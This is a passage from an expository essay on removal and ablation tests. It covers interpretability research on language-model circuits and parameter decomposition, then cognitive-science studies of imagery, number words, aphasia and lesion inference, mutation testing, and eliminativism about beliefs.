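The input gets a negative value because adding it to a network without the self-connection makes the network freeze. In the real network, the input also had a large negative Shapley value, although it had seemed unimportant when removed alone. Removing parts in combination therefore pointed to the half of the mechanism that single removals had missed, but to explain it, Fakhar and Hilgetag had to look at the wiring and record the neurons' activity during play.

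They treat the Shapley ranking as the more accurate one, but which ranking is more accurate depends on the question. The Shapley ranking put neuron 0 first among the neurons, although the network plays about as well without it. An engineer who wants to know whether neuron 0 can be removed should rely on the test that removes it alone. Shapley values are more useful for deciding which parts to investigate, because they include a part's effects in damaged versions of the network that the engineer may never encounter.

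### Removing everything outside a circuit

The usual test of a circuit is to keep it and remove everything else. For the names task, Wang and colleagues set three standards. Let $F(S)$ be the average margin when only the components in $S$ are kept, let $M$ be the whole model, and let $C$ be the circuit.

- Faithfulness: $F(C)$ is close to $F(M)$.
- Completeness: $F(C\setminus K)$ is close to $F(M\setminus K)$ for every set $K$ of circuit components, so the circuit and the model still agree after losing the same parts.
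- Minimality: for every component $v$ in the circuit, there is some set $K$ whose removal makes $v$ matter, so that $F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))$ differs clearly from $F(C\setminus K)$.

A proposed circuit containing only A and B is faithful, because those two parts light the lamp. It is incomplete, because removing B turns the light off in the circuit but not in the full system. Adding C makes the circuit complete. The larger circuit is also minimal despite the spare battery, because B is needed once C is removed.

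The 26-head circuit kept 87% of the model's margin of 3.56. Completeness was harder to judge because 26 heads have 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues removed random subsets and whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, from both the circuit and the model, and the two margins stayed close. When they instead built subsets one head at a time, choosing each head to widen the gap, they found differences of up to 3.09. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers was about as faithful as the full one, so faithfulness alone would not have shown that the simpler circuit was missing anything.

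Vaidyanathan and colleagues found another sign that the circuit does not work in isolation. Removing its 26 heads lowered the margin by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads push the output toward the right name while the circuit is intact and toward the wrong one when it is missing. A test that always removes those 118 heads can't detect this change.

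### Learning what can go

In *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reverse the usual question of a removal test by asking which components were probably still there, given that the network got the task right.

We initially treat all eight combinations of the lamp's parts as equally likely. Three of them light the lamp: A with B, A with C, and all three parts. Given that the lamp is lit, A is certainly present, and batteries B and C are each present with probability 2/3. The full distribution also shows something these separate probabilities don't, which is that if B is missing, C must be present. In general, the probability that a part is present when the task succeeds is near 1 for a necessary part, near 0 for a part that interferes with the task, and near 1/2 for an irrelevant part.

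Nam and colleagues removed combinations of units from a small network that answers 36 kinds of question about 350 animals. They targeted the 24 units that represent which kind of question to answer. Knowing whether one unit was present reduced the uncertainty about which kind of question the network was answering by only about 4%, while knowing the whole pattern of removals reduced it by 82.6%. Within a single kind of question, though, the units' roles were nearly independent, so most of the gain came from combining weak evidence from many units rather than from complicated interactions between them. The method gets much harder in larger networks, since even 24 units can be removed in nearly 17 million different patterns.

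All these methods take the parts as given, and the neurons or heads that engineers build may not be the parts into which a network's computation naturally divides. Parameter decomposition tries to find better ones. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the approach, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* made it cheaper. It writes each table of weights as a sum of simple tables, called subcomponents. A second, small network then estimates the importance $g$ of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 to 1. During training, the program multiplies each subcomponent by

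$$m=g+(1-g)\,r$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with $g=1$ stays whole, and one with $g=0$ can lose any fraction of itself. Training rewards matching the original network's output and penalises high values of $g$, so a subcomponent should keep a high value only if the network really needs it.

The random fractions matter because parts can cancel each other out. Suppose one part adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so if a test only removed them together, both would seem unimportant. Removing half of the first and none of the second changes the output by −1.5, which, together with the first result, shows that both are active. The method worked well in toy networks with known answers. One network calculated 100 functions with only 50 neurons, and the method found 100 subcomponents in its input weights, one for each function.

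### Readable circuits that mislead

Another way to get understandable parts is to train a network with few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a transformer's weights to zero, then pruned the model for one task at a time. The small circuits that remained often contained neurons that matched natural concepts.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models and also found small, readable circuits, but these often worked differently from the full model. For example, after "when leo ran to the beach," the model should continue with "he". In the full model, an attention head attended strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every word, and the circuit succeeded only because its remaining parts responded only to names.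 In another circuit, a node that responded to male names in the full model responded to female names after pruning.

The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned on examples in which the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could find the right pronoun from the first name or by reversing the second name's gender. The full model still got 81% right when both names had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the second method. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that almost always gave the wrong pronoun on same-gender sentences.

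Pruning could even find a circuit for a task the model had never learned. Drori pruned a model to predict the word "when" after sentences with a female name and "is" after those with a male name. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. These nodes are a circuit by the usual test. The model has so many nodes that a search can find removals whose side effects happen to produce the desired answer.

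Drori says this objection applies to the pruning, not to training models with few connections. The pruning also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, which may give more faithful circuits. But the problem also occurs outside pruning. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a tool that approximates a model's feed-forward blocks with simpler parts. In a toy model whose workings were known, the tool replaced a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same output.

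### Letting an adversary choose

A researcher who works on parameter decomposition replied to Drori that the same thing happens in that field, and suggested a remedy. Whoever proposes a circuit chooses which parts to keep. An adversary then chooses which of the other parts to remove, and by how much, to make the circuit fail. If those other parts don't matter, removing them in any combination or amount should do little harm.

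In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) built such an adversary into parameter decomposition. The adversary starts from a pattern of partial removals and adjusts that pattern step by step to increase the error. They used the method on a language model with 67 million parameters and found about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model needed about 205 for each token.

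In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The researchers looked for the subcomponents behind this prediction twice, with and without an adversary in the search. These are the probabilities of "her" when they kept each set and treated the rest in three ways:

| Treatment of the other subcomponents | 6 kept (no adversary in the search) | 150 kept (adversary in the search) |
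|---|---|---|
| Removed completely | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Removed by random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Removed by amounts the adversary chose | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The set of six is easy to interpret because four of its members carry the information that a princess is female and two respond to the verb. It also predicts "her" better than the full model does, which should make a researcher suspicious. Complete removal had taken out the parts that favour other words, so nothing counteracted the six. When the adversary left some of those parts in place, the prediction of "her" almost disappeared. The six are sufficient for the prediction when everything else is removed, but they are a small part of how the full model makes it.

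Bushnaq and colleagues give a more general reason to require that unneeded parts be removable in any combination. Without this requirement, someone could invent a separate part for every text, each reproducing the model's output on that text. This lookup table would pass perfectly if the test always removed all the other parts together, but it fails when some of them stay in, because they interfere.

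An adversary can also be too strong. If 10,000 unused parts each add or subtract 0.001 at random, their total is close to 0, but an adversary that removes only the ones that add will shift the output by about 5, and a good explanation will fail the test. To limit this, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary share its choices across a whole batch of texts, so it can't tailor them to the noise in one. Even so, their decomposition survives only a weak attack. After the adversary had adjusted its choices for 20 steps, the model's output had a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.83 from the original, and after 320 steps it was 40.2.

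They have no firm rule for how strong the adversary should be, but suggest that an explanation should at least survive the removals people intend to make. This standard is fairly easy to meet for someone who wants to edit one behaviour, but much harder for someone who wants to combine explanations of single sentences into an account of the whole model, because parts irrelevant to one sentence have to stay in place for the others.

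## Testing which representations people need

A researcher can test whether the language model BERT uses part of speech by erasing that information from its activations and running the remaining layers. Nobody can do this to a person, because a mental image of a letter, or the thought that a cup holds exactly nine spools, has no separate location in the brain from which a surgeon could remove it without affecting anything else.

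Psychologists use indirect methods to test which representations people need. They briefly disrupt a patch of the brain, or give people a second task that competes with the first. They also study patients who have lost an ability through injury, and people who never had the representation. In each case something is missing, but it may not be the representation itself. The person may have lost only access to it, the attention needed to use it, or a habitual strategy that other strategies could replace.

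### Disrupting visual cortex

People asked whether a light bulb is wider than a tennis ball usually report picturing the two and comparing them. In the 1970s psychologists began to argue about whether the picture helps people reach the answer. Zenon Pylyshyn held that imagery relies on descriptions, as language does. Stephen Kosslyn held that images depict objects, so that distances within the representation correspond to distances on the object.

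The primary visual cortex (area 17), at the back of the brain, is laid out as a map of the visual field. Kosslyn (2005), in *Mental Images and the Brain*, describes brain-scanning experiments in which imagining small objects activated the part of the map for the centre of vision, and imagining large ones activated parts further out. But this activity could be a by-product of imagining rather than something imagining depends on.

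Kosslyn, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (1999), in *The Role of Area 17 in Visual Imagery*, tested whether imagery depends on area 17 by disrupting it. In a first experiment, people closed their eyes, visualised sets of stripes and compared properties such as their lengths, while a scanner confirmed that area 17 was active. In a second, the researchers held a magnetic coil over the back of the head and sent repeated pulses into the cortex before people did the same task. People performed worse than after a sham treatment, and the drop was about as large when they looked at real stripes. *Involvement of primary visual cortex in visual mental imagery* (1999) reports a similar result with imagined letters. Stimulation after a delay of at least 300 milliseconds slowed people's answers, compared with stimulation with the coil turned through 90 degrees.

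The pulses removed normal activity from a patch of cortex, and possibly from elsewhere. Pascual-Leone, Walsh and Rothwell (2000), in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation in cognitive neuroscience*, acknowledge that the effects may spread along nerve pathways to distant sites. A sham treatment controls for what people expect, but not for this spread. Equal losses in seeing and imagining also don't prove that the two share a picture, because a lapse of attention could impair both.

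Martha Farah and colleagues estimated how large an object one patient could imagine before and after surgeons removed one of her occipital lobes, which contain the visual cortex. Afterward, her images were about half as wide but just as tall. Kosslyn's theory predicts this, because each hemisphere maps mainly one side of the visual field but covers its full height. A general loss of attention would not predict it. This is better evidence than the results from magnetic pulses, although it comes mostly from one patient.

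Other patients are harder to reconcile with the theory. *Vividness of visual imagery questionnaire scores* (2022) cites people whose imagery suffered after damage to the left temporal lobe, though their primary visual cortex was intact. It also cites a patient with damage to other visual areas who had serious trouble seeing but could still visualise vividly. According to *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* (2024), Paolo Bartolomeo concludes from such evidence that the left fusiform gyrus is the important area, while Nadine Dijkstra proposes that imagery can use early visual cortex but doesn't always.

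Kosslyn's own review of more than 50 scanning studies supports the same conclusion as Dijkstra's work. Early visual cortex tended to be active when a task required fine details of shape, and inactive when it required only locations or directions. So area 17 may be necessary for comparing imagined stripes but not for imagining a route.

Even for the stripes, the loss of performance after the pulses shows only that area 17 is causally relevant, not that the image is a picture. To reach that conclusion, Kosslyn adds the premise that activity in area 17 depicts objects during perception and so presumably does the same in imagery. Pylyshyn denied that evidence about the brain could bear on the question, which seems too strong.

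Such effects may also not be reliable. *The oblique effect in visual working memory is enhanced by distraction* (2026) discusses a meta-analysis of magnetic stimulation in a related task, remembering something just seen. The meta-analysis concluded that people use their sensory cortex for this task, but it ignored the direction of each effect. If pulses lower accuracy by 5 points in one experiment and raise it by 5 in another, the average size is 5 but the average effect is 0. With direction included, the meta-analysis found no overall effect.

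### Keeping the words busy

An English speaker who watches nine spools of thread drop into a cup will probably count them in words. Magnetic pulses can't target those words specifically, but talking can interfere with them. In *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation*, Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2012) had 35 people in Boston repeat radio news aloud as they heard it, which psychologists call verbal shadowing. Meanwhile, an experimenter set out 4 to 12 spools, and the participant had to set out the same number of balloons.

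The researchers had already given these tasks, without shadowing, to the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no words for exact numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Task | English speakers, shadowing | Pirahã |
|---|---|---|
| Balloons alongside a row of spools | 91 | 96 |
| Same, with the row broken into uneven groups | 97 | 89 |
| Row at right angles to the balloons | 86 | 39 |
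| Row hidden before the answer | 84 | 43 |
| Spools dropped one at a time into an opaque cup | 54 | 32 |

Pilot tests suggested that English-speaking adults would make hardly any mistakes without shadowing. The cup task is the best test of counting because people never see the whole set, so they can't use its length as a clue.

The errors suggest how people were doing the task. Humans share with many animals an approximate sense of quantity, whose error grows in proportion to the number. If the standard deviation of the answers is $k$ times the number $n$, then dividing it by the average answer gives about $k$ for every $n$. Counting produces a different pattern. If a person independently misses each item with probability $p$, the ratio is

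$$\frac{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}{n(1-p)}=\sqrt{\frac{p}{(1-p)\,n}}$$

so it halves when the number of items quadruples. In the cup task, the ratio showed no trend in either group. It averaged 0.14 for the English speakers and 0.21 for the Pirahã, so both groups seem to have been estimating.

A second experiment, with 15 people, tested when words matter. Accuracy was 53% when people shadowed throughout, 66% when they shadowed only while the spools went into the cup, and 87% when they shadowed only while setting out the balloons. Words therefore seem to matter mainly for registering the quantity. But the ratio was also flat when people shadowed only while setting out the balloons, though they had presumably counted the spools. Frank and colleagues suggest that some estimation at the answering stage hid the trend. If so, a flat ratio is weaker evidence of pure estimation than it first appears.

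To check whether any demanding second task would stop people from counting, the researchers asked 24 students to remember either a string of consonants or a sequence of positions on a grid. They adjusted the lengths for each student until both memory tasks disrupted a visual search task equally. The students then watched dots appear one by one and reproduced the number. They were right 86% of the time while remembering positions and 72% while remembering consonants. The spread of their answers relative to the number of dots fell with larger numbers when they were remembering positions, as it should for counting, but stayed flat when they were remembering consonants.

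These figures leave out trials in which a student misremembered the consonants or positions. This excluded 58.4% of the consonant trials and 36.7% of the position trials, which is a lot of data to discard, although including them did not change the pattern. The higher error rate for consonants suggests that counting also disrupted memory for them, as we would expect if counting and remembering consonants both rely on inner speech.

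So there is a good case that the consonants took away more than attention. They briefly blocked the participants' access to number words, and with it their usual strategy, but left their knowledge of numbers intact. When the spools were in view, some people managed without the words by grouping the spools or mentally pairing them with balloons. People trained on an abacus can keep track of exact numbers by picturing one. Number words are therefore necessary for someone who has no other exact method ready.

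Researchers have used the same technique to study whether language affects perception. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and Russian speakers seem to see a larger difference between the two than English speakers. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* (2013) explains that if the words are active during the task, a verbal second task should remove this advantage and a non-verbal one should not. Both predictions held. The paper adds that people need not have been naming the colours on purpose. *Shared Principles of Individuation Underpin Object–Event Correspondences Cross‐Linguistically* (2026) cites similar results for motion, along with some studies that disagree.

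The choice of second task can change the conclusion, and *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* (2026) finds that researchers use many different ones. In *Recursion beyond language* (2026), people judged visual patterns while retrieving words, doing arithmetic or matching pictures. Retrieving words and doing arithmetic both lowered their accuracy. The word task alone might have suggested that people needed language to judge the patterns, but the arithmetic result leaves two explanations: either both tasks draw on a broader resource, or people do arithmetic in words.

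### Calculating after losing grammar

Studying people with aphasia can help show whether arithmetic depends on language. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men with extensive left-hemisphere damage. All had been injured at least three years earlier and had stable symptoms. None could build a sentence or reliably tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man".

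| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching such spoken sentences to pictures (of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Naming pictures aloud (of 60) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Subtraction (of 20) | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Multiplication (of 20) | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Subtraction with the larger number first or second (of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Sums with brackets (of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The last two tests involve structure that resembles grammar. 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 differ in which number comes first, much as the two sentences differ in who killed whom. Brackets group numbers as clauses group words. The answer to 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6, but ignoring the brackets and working from left to right gives 24. The three men together made only seven errors of that kind.

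They didn't seem to be calculating in number words either. S.A. matched spoken numbers between 20 and 100 to the right digits only 46% of the time. S.O. got 14% right when he labelled quantities of counters with written number words. Yet all three labelled quantities up to 20 perfectly when they could write digits.

This is consistent with the shadowing experiments, because an adult can need number words in one situation but not in another. The students had to keep track of a hidden quantity on the spot, without writing anything down, and they lost their usual method only for the length of a trial. The patients could use digits and paper, and had years to learn to rely on them.

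It is less clear what the injuries had removed. Varley and colleagues offer two explanations. Grammar and arithmetic may have separate mechanisms, or they may share one that still worked but that the patients could no longer access for language. The patients also kept part of their vocabulary, since each matched at least 57 of 66 words to the right picture.

In a 2024 Nature article, Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson make cases like these central to their argument that language is mainly a tool for communication and not for thought. They say language is not necessary for thought, because some people with severe aphasia can still calculate, solve logical problems and reason about what others believe. They say it is not sufficient either, because some people speak fluently but reason poorly. They also cite scans in which the brain's language areas are largely inactive during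 many kinds of reasoning.

The first step is logically strong, because even one person who can calculate without grammar shows that calculation does not always require it, however many other patients fail. The conclusion about thought in general is harder to establish, because it has to cover many kinds of thinking and account for the words and written symbols that patients such as S.A. still have. Fedorenko and Gibson also helped run the shadowing experiments, in which people lost track of exact quantities without their number words. Most people may therefore use language to keep count even if calculation does not require it.

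Some more recent studies of patients have produced different results from Varley's. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* (2025) linked poor exact-number skills to damage in left frontal and temporal areas associated with language. The link disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the severity of each person's aphasia, whereas the results for approximate skills changed little. People may calculate badly because they have lost language, or the same injuries may tend to damage two neighbouring systems. Adjusting for aphasia would remove the link in either case, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

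*Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* (2026) describes a comparison of 28 healthy people with 14 patients who had logopenic primary progressive aphasia, a degenerative disease that impairs language. Calculation was the patients' worst number skill, the opposite of what we might expect from Varley's patients. But the logopenic patients' overall number scores were still lower than the healthy group's after the researchers adjusted for language. *Beyond language* (2026) connects the deficits to the parietal lobes, which process quantity and which this disease often affects. Aphasia and poor arithmetic can therefore occur together without one causing the other.

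### From a lesion to a claim of necessity

A patient who has lost an ability is much harder to interpret than one who has kept it. Klink, Aubry and colleagues (2021) point out in *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* that human lesions are often large and vary greatly between patients, and that there are usually no test results from before the injury.

Seghier and Price (2023), in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, list ten such difficulties. One is that a stroke tends to damage regions supplied by the same artery together. Suppose damage to region X always abolishes speech and damage to region Y alone never does. If one artery supplies both, 36 of 40 patients with damage to Y may also have damage to X. Then 90% of patients with damage to Y can't speak, and Y looks important although it does nothing for speech.

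A necessary region can also look unimportant. If speech needs both X and another region Z, damage to either abolishes it. In a group of patients who can't speak, perhaps half have damage to X and half to Z, so neither lesion is common to all of them. A region can therefore be necessary for an ability even though damage to that region isn't necessary for losing the ability. To show that X is necessary for speech, a researcher has to start with patients who have damage to X and find that all of them have lost speech.

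Seghier and Price accept that researchers can sometimes infer necessity from lesions, for example when the relation between lesion and symptom does not change over time or differ between people. This amounts to three demands:

- The loss has to be stable. In a hypothetical example of theirs, three patients have similar damage to the left frontal lobe. Two of them have trouble speaking at the first test and only one does later.
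- There must be no other route to the same behaviour. Some people may have used different regions for a task even before their injury, and others may switch to them afterwards, as animals do in many of the experiments on compensation.
- The result has to hold across people and contexts. Age, motivation and therapy can all affect whether a lesion produces a symptom, and so can the choice of test.

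These demands are hard to meet together. Lasting deficits can follow small brainstem lesions, but elsewhere they tend to follow very large lesions, which make it harder to find the part responsible. Seghier and Price therefore prefer to call a region "critical", which implies only that damage to it affects processing and may produce symptoms at some point.

Seghier and Price also discuss a more radical view from the biologist Paul Grobstein, who argued that lesions can prove that a circuit is adequate for a behaviour, but not that it is necessary. On his view, a lesion shows how much the undamaged remainder can do. They think he is right wherever the effects of damage vary with time, person or context. His principle fits Varley's patients well, because the safest conclusion from their scores is that what was left of their brains was adequate for arithmetic. Their scores show that some brains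 can calculate this way, but not that every brain could after the same injury.

### People who never had the representation

About 4% of people cannot call up a visual image at will, a condition called aphantasia. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* (2025) notes that they do not report trouble understanding speech or writing, which is puzzling if understanding relies on images. Phillips, in *Aphantasia reimagined*, quotes Francis Galton's 1880 observation that people who reported no mental pictures could still describe things as if they had them, and could even become first-rate painters.

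Galton identified these people by asking them to picture their breakfast table and describe what they saw, and researchers still rely mainly on questionnaires. *Missing images* (2025) reports that when people with aphantasia imagine something, their pupils contract less than other people's. The condition is therefore probably more than a difference in how people talk about their experience, though some people may just describe the same experience more modestly.

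People with aphantasia, who lack mental imagery, recall fewer details of their own past, including times, places and emotions as well as sights. They also react less than others to frightening stories, though not to frightening pictures. A reading comprehension test would not detect these differences. However, no experiment removed these people's imagery while leaving the rest of their brains unchanged, so some other difference in their brains might affect both imagery and memory.

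It isn't certain that people with aphantasia lack the representation. In 2025, researchers scanned them while they tried to imagine things and found activity in the primary visual cortex. UNSW's *Mind blindness decoded* (2025), a university announcement of the result, describes any images produced as unconscious. Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025), in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, replied that this activity lacks the resemblance to perception that normally goes with imagery, so it should not count as imagery. *Aphantasia*, a conference report on three people with the condition, reports that researchers could still read the orientation of stripes from the participants' early visual cortex while they held the stripes they had just seen in memory.

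If the images are there but unconscious, then aphantasia removes only the experience of imagery, and good performance shows that people can do without it. If Scholz and colleagues are right, people with aphantasia manage with some other representation. Neither possibility refutes Kosslyn's claim about comparing stripes, since an area that most people need could be unnecessary for someone who has used another method since childhood. The scans so far show only that information is present. Disrupting the visual cortex of people with aphantasia during the stripe task would test whether they use that information.

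### Needed to learn or needed to use

A representation may be necessary for acquiring a skill but unnecessary for exercising it afterwards, just as many children learn to ride a bicycle with stabilisers and then ride without them. Tests on skilled adults therefore can't establish how they became skilled.

Magnetic pulses, shadowing and adult injuries remove something from a person who has already learned, like switching off a layer in a trained network. Lifelong absence is more like training the network without the layer. Varley's patients had learned arithmetic decades before their injuries, while their language was intact. Varley and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the mature mind, and accept that number words may be important when children learn about numbers. They are more doubtful that children need grammar for this, because some people with developmental language disorders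 are good at mathematics.

Studies of the Pirahã come closer to testing learning. Peter Gordon reported in 2004 that the Pirahã failed at simple matching tasks, and concluded that without number words they had no concept of exact quantity. The later results in the table above contradict this. The Pirahã matched balloons to a visible row of spools 96% of the time, so a person can evidently learn and use the idea of an exact match without number words. They did have difficulty keeping an exact quantity in mind when they could not line up the two sets.

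The English speakers had used number words all their lives and lost access to them for only a few minutes. They scored 86% with the row at right angles, compared with 39% for the Pirahã, and 84% with the row hidden, compared with 43%. Years of using exact numbers may have taught them strategies that still work when the words are unavailable. But they also had years of schooling, and many came from in and around a selective university, so number words are only one of the differences between the groups.

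In 2008, Brian Butterworth and colleagues reported evidence against the need for number words. They tested children aged 4 to 7 who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, Australian languages in which number words are few or little used. These children did as well as English-speaking children. Frank and colleagues object that the English speakers did badly, getting fewer than half of problems like 3 + 1 right and about a fifth of problems like 5 + 3. If those children weren't using the number words they had, the comparison can't show how much the words help.

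A more direct experiment would use tally marks or an abacus to teach exact quantities to adults who have no number words, and then test them with the opaque cup. If they learned to match the spools exactly, and still could after the tally marks or abacus were taken away, number words would be unnecessary for learning or using the skill.

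## Removing rules, symbols and beliefs

Here is a five-line program that prints the middle price of the items in a shopping basket:

```
1  declare prices as a list
2  remember each price after looking it up once
3  for every item in the basket, look up its price and add it to prices
4  sort prices from lowest to highest
5  print the price in the middle of the list
```

A removal test that deletes a line from this program can give misleading results, even though a programmer can see every part and knows what each one is for.

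If we delete line 4 and run the program on items that cost 2, 3 and 7, in that order, it still prints 3. If the items come in the order 7, 2, 3, it prints 2 instead of 3. Three different prices can come in six orders, and in two of those the middle price is already in the middle. So if we test only one randomly ordered basket, we have a one in three chance of missing the sort's effect.

Deleting line 2 never changes the output. But if the basket holds 1,000 items of 20 kinds, the program has to look up 1,000 prices instead of 20, so the line may still be necessary for getting the answer in time.

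Deleting line 1 can stop the program from running. In many languages, a program can't add prices to a list that hasn't been declared. Perl, by default, creates a list the first time a program adds something to it, so a Perl version would run without line 1 and print the right price. In Perl's strict mode, the same deletion stops the program. Line 1 plays no part in finding the middle price in either mode. The crash comes from the language's syntax rules, and deleting a single bracket could cause one too.

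### Mutation testing

Software engineers use a systematic version of this test called mutation testing, which Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward described in 1978. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a deleted line or a plus sign turned into a minus, and runs the program's tests on every copy, or mutant. A mutant is "killed" if at least one test fails. The tool discards mutants that break the rules of the language, which deals with the problem of the missing declaration.

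Let $M$ be the number of mutants that remain, $K$ the number killed, and $E$ the number that give the same output as the original on every possible input. The tests then score

$$\frac{K}{M-E}$$

Deleting each line of the basket program in turn gives five mutants. In a language that requires declarations, the tool discards the first mutant, so $M=4$. The mutant without line 2 always prints the right price, so $E=1$. Suppose the only test uses prices of 2, 3 and 7 in that order. It kills the mutants without lines 3 and 5 but not the one without the sort, so the score is 2/3. Adding a test with the order 7, 2, 3 raises the score to 1.

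The score measures the quality of the tests rather than the program. When a mutant survives, engineers usually suspect that the tests are too weak. The same suspicion is useful when removing part of a neural network has no visible effect. For instance, one of Ye's sorting networks needed three components for ordinary lists, but a test on long lists alone would have made those components look unimportant.

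Finding $E$ is harder, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs always give the same output. Someone has to work it out from the code, case by case. A line whose removal has changed no test result may still matter on an input nobody has tried.

### Damage that does not stop the system

Allen Newell recognised in his 1975 speech recognition tutorial that ablation works only on systems that degrade gracefully, meaning they keep working when components are missing or impaired. Suppose a speech recogniser has four parts and gets 90% of words right. If removing any one part reduces this to zero, the engineer learns only that it can't run without all four. If removing each part in turn leaves accuracy at 85%, 70%, 60% and 20%, the engineer learns how much each part adds to the other three.

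Neural networks often degrade gracefully when damaged. *Focal and Diffuse Lesions of Cognitive Models* (Small, 1991) credits them with making it possible to study damage to models of the mind. But the method can also work on a system of explicit rules if the damage is mild enough.

Kimberg and Farah (1993), in *A Unified Account of Cognitive Impairments Following Frontal Lobe Damage*, used a rule-based model to explain why damage to the frontal lobes can impair tasks that seem to have little in common. Patients may struggle with the Stroop task, in which people see a word such as "blue" printed in red ink and must name the ink colour or read the word. They may also struggle with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the correct feature changes without warning. Patients also have trouble performing sequences of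 movements and remembering where they learned something. One common explanation is that they have lost a "central executive" that coordinates the rest of the mind.

The model had no central executive. It consisted of IF-THEN rules and a working memory that held goals, features of the current stimulus and stored facts. When several rules fit the contents of working memory, the one with the highest activation was carried out. Each rule's activation came from a fixed baseline, a temporary boost if the model had just used the rule, random noise, and the strength of the associations between the relevant items in working memory. To simulate brain damage, Kimberg and Farah weakened all these associations and left the rules alone. An earlier conference paper, *A Production System Model of Cognitive Impairments Following Frontal Lobe Damage* (1992), gives the number of errors in 1,000 trials of each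 task:

| Task | Intact | Weakened by 50% | Weakened by 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop, naming the ink | 10 | 77 | 283 |
| Stroop, reading the word | 0 | 2 | 80 |
| Card sorting | 4 | 82 | 363 |
| Sequence of movements | 0 | 77 | 531 |
| Remembering the context | 2 | 81 | 379 |
| Recognising an item | 0 | 1 | 22 |

An example with invented numbers shows why weaker associations lead to errors. Suppose the task is to name the ink. The rule for naming ink has a baseline of 1 and gets 5 from associations. The rule for reading words has a baseline of 1.5, because people read more often than they name colours, and gets 1 from associations. The ink rule leads by 6 to 2.5, a gap that noise will rarely overcome. After the associations lose 80% of their strength, the totals are 2 and 1.7, and a little noise can make the model read the word. If the task is to read the word, the higher baseline helps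 the correct rule, so the model makes fewer errors.

The boost for a recently used rule also matters more once the associations are weak. In the card-sorting task with 80% damage, 282 of the 363 errors repeated the rule from the previous trial. Patients make the same kind of error when they keep sorting by a feature that is no longer correct.

Deleting rules would have been much less informative. The context task used only one rule, so without it the model would have produced no answer, whereas patients do answer and often name the wrong source. Without the rule for naming the ink color, the model would have read the word on every trial.

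The model shows that one kind of damage could produce all these symptoms, so the symptoms alone are not good evidence for a central executive. But the model also seems to predict that a patient who fails one of these tasks will fail the others, and often the patient doesn't. Kimberg and Farah suggest that different frontal areas may maintain associations between different kinds of items, which is plausible but makes the theory harder to refute.

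### Letters and words

In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a removal test for written English in which someone tries to restore deleted letters. If people can restore a text that has lost half its letters, at least half of it was redundant. Most readers can restore a sentence with no vowels, such as "Th· b·ys n··r th· c·r gr··t th· g·y".

Readers still identify words by their letters, and sometimes one letter decides the meaning. With a letter missing, "The treaty is no· binding" could be read as "now binding" or "not binding".

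The result of a test also depends on the size of the unit removed. A reader can restore "boys" in the sentence above after losing any one of its letters, but not after losing the whole word. So the word is necessary for knowing who greets the guy, although no single letter is. A test that removed only single letters would miss this. It would also be testing units too small to carry the word's meaning, since the letter "b" doesn't stand for any part of a boy.

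Single neurons may be the wrong unit to remove for similar reasons, so concept erasure removes directions in activation space instead. It is even less clear what a researcher would have to remove to delete a belief.

### Can a person lose one belief?

Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator. He has forgotten nothing else. Most people find this story easy to understand, and Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, use it to show what we normally assume about beliefs. Their argument has four steps:

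1. Ordinary talk treats beliefs as separate states that have meanings and cause behaviour. A person can gain or lose them one at a time, and one belief can influence a piece of reasoning while another plays no part in it.
2. Some neural networks have no separate part for each proposition they store. Each proposition depends on many weights, and each weight helps to store many propositions.
3. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether one stored proposition played a role in producing a particular answer.
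4. So if human memory works like these networks, nothing in it matches our idea of a belief, and there are no beliefs.

The conclusion is a form of eliminativism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* defines as the claim that some or all of the mental states that common sense posits don't exist. Ramsey and colleagues argue only that this conclusion follows if human memory works this way, not that it does.

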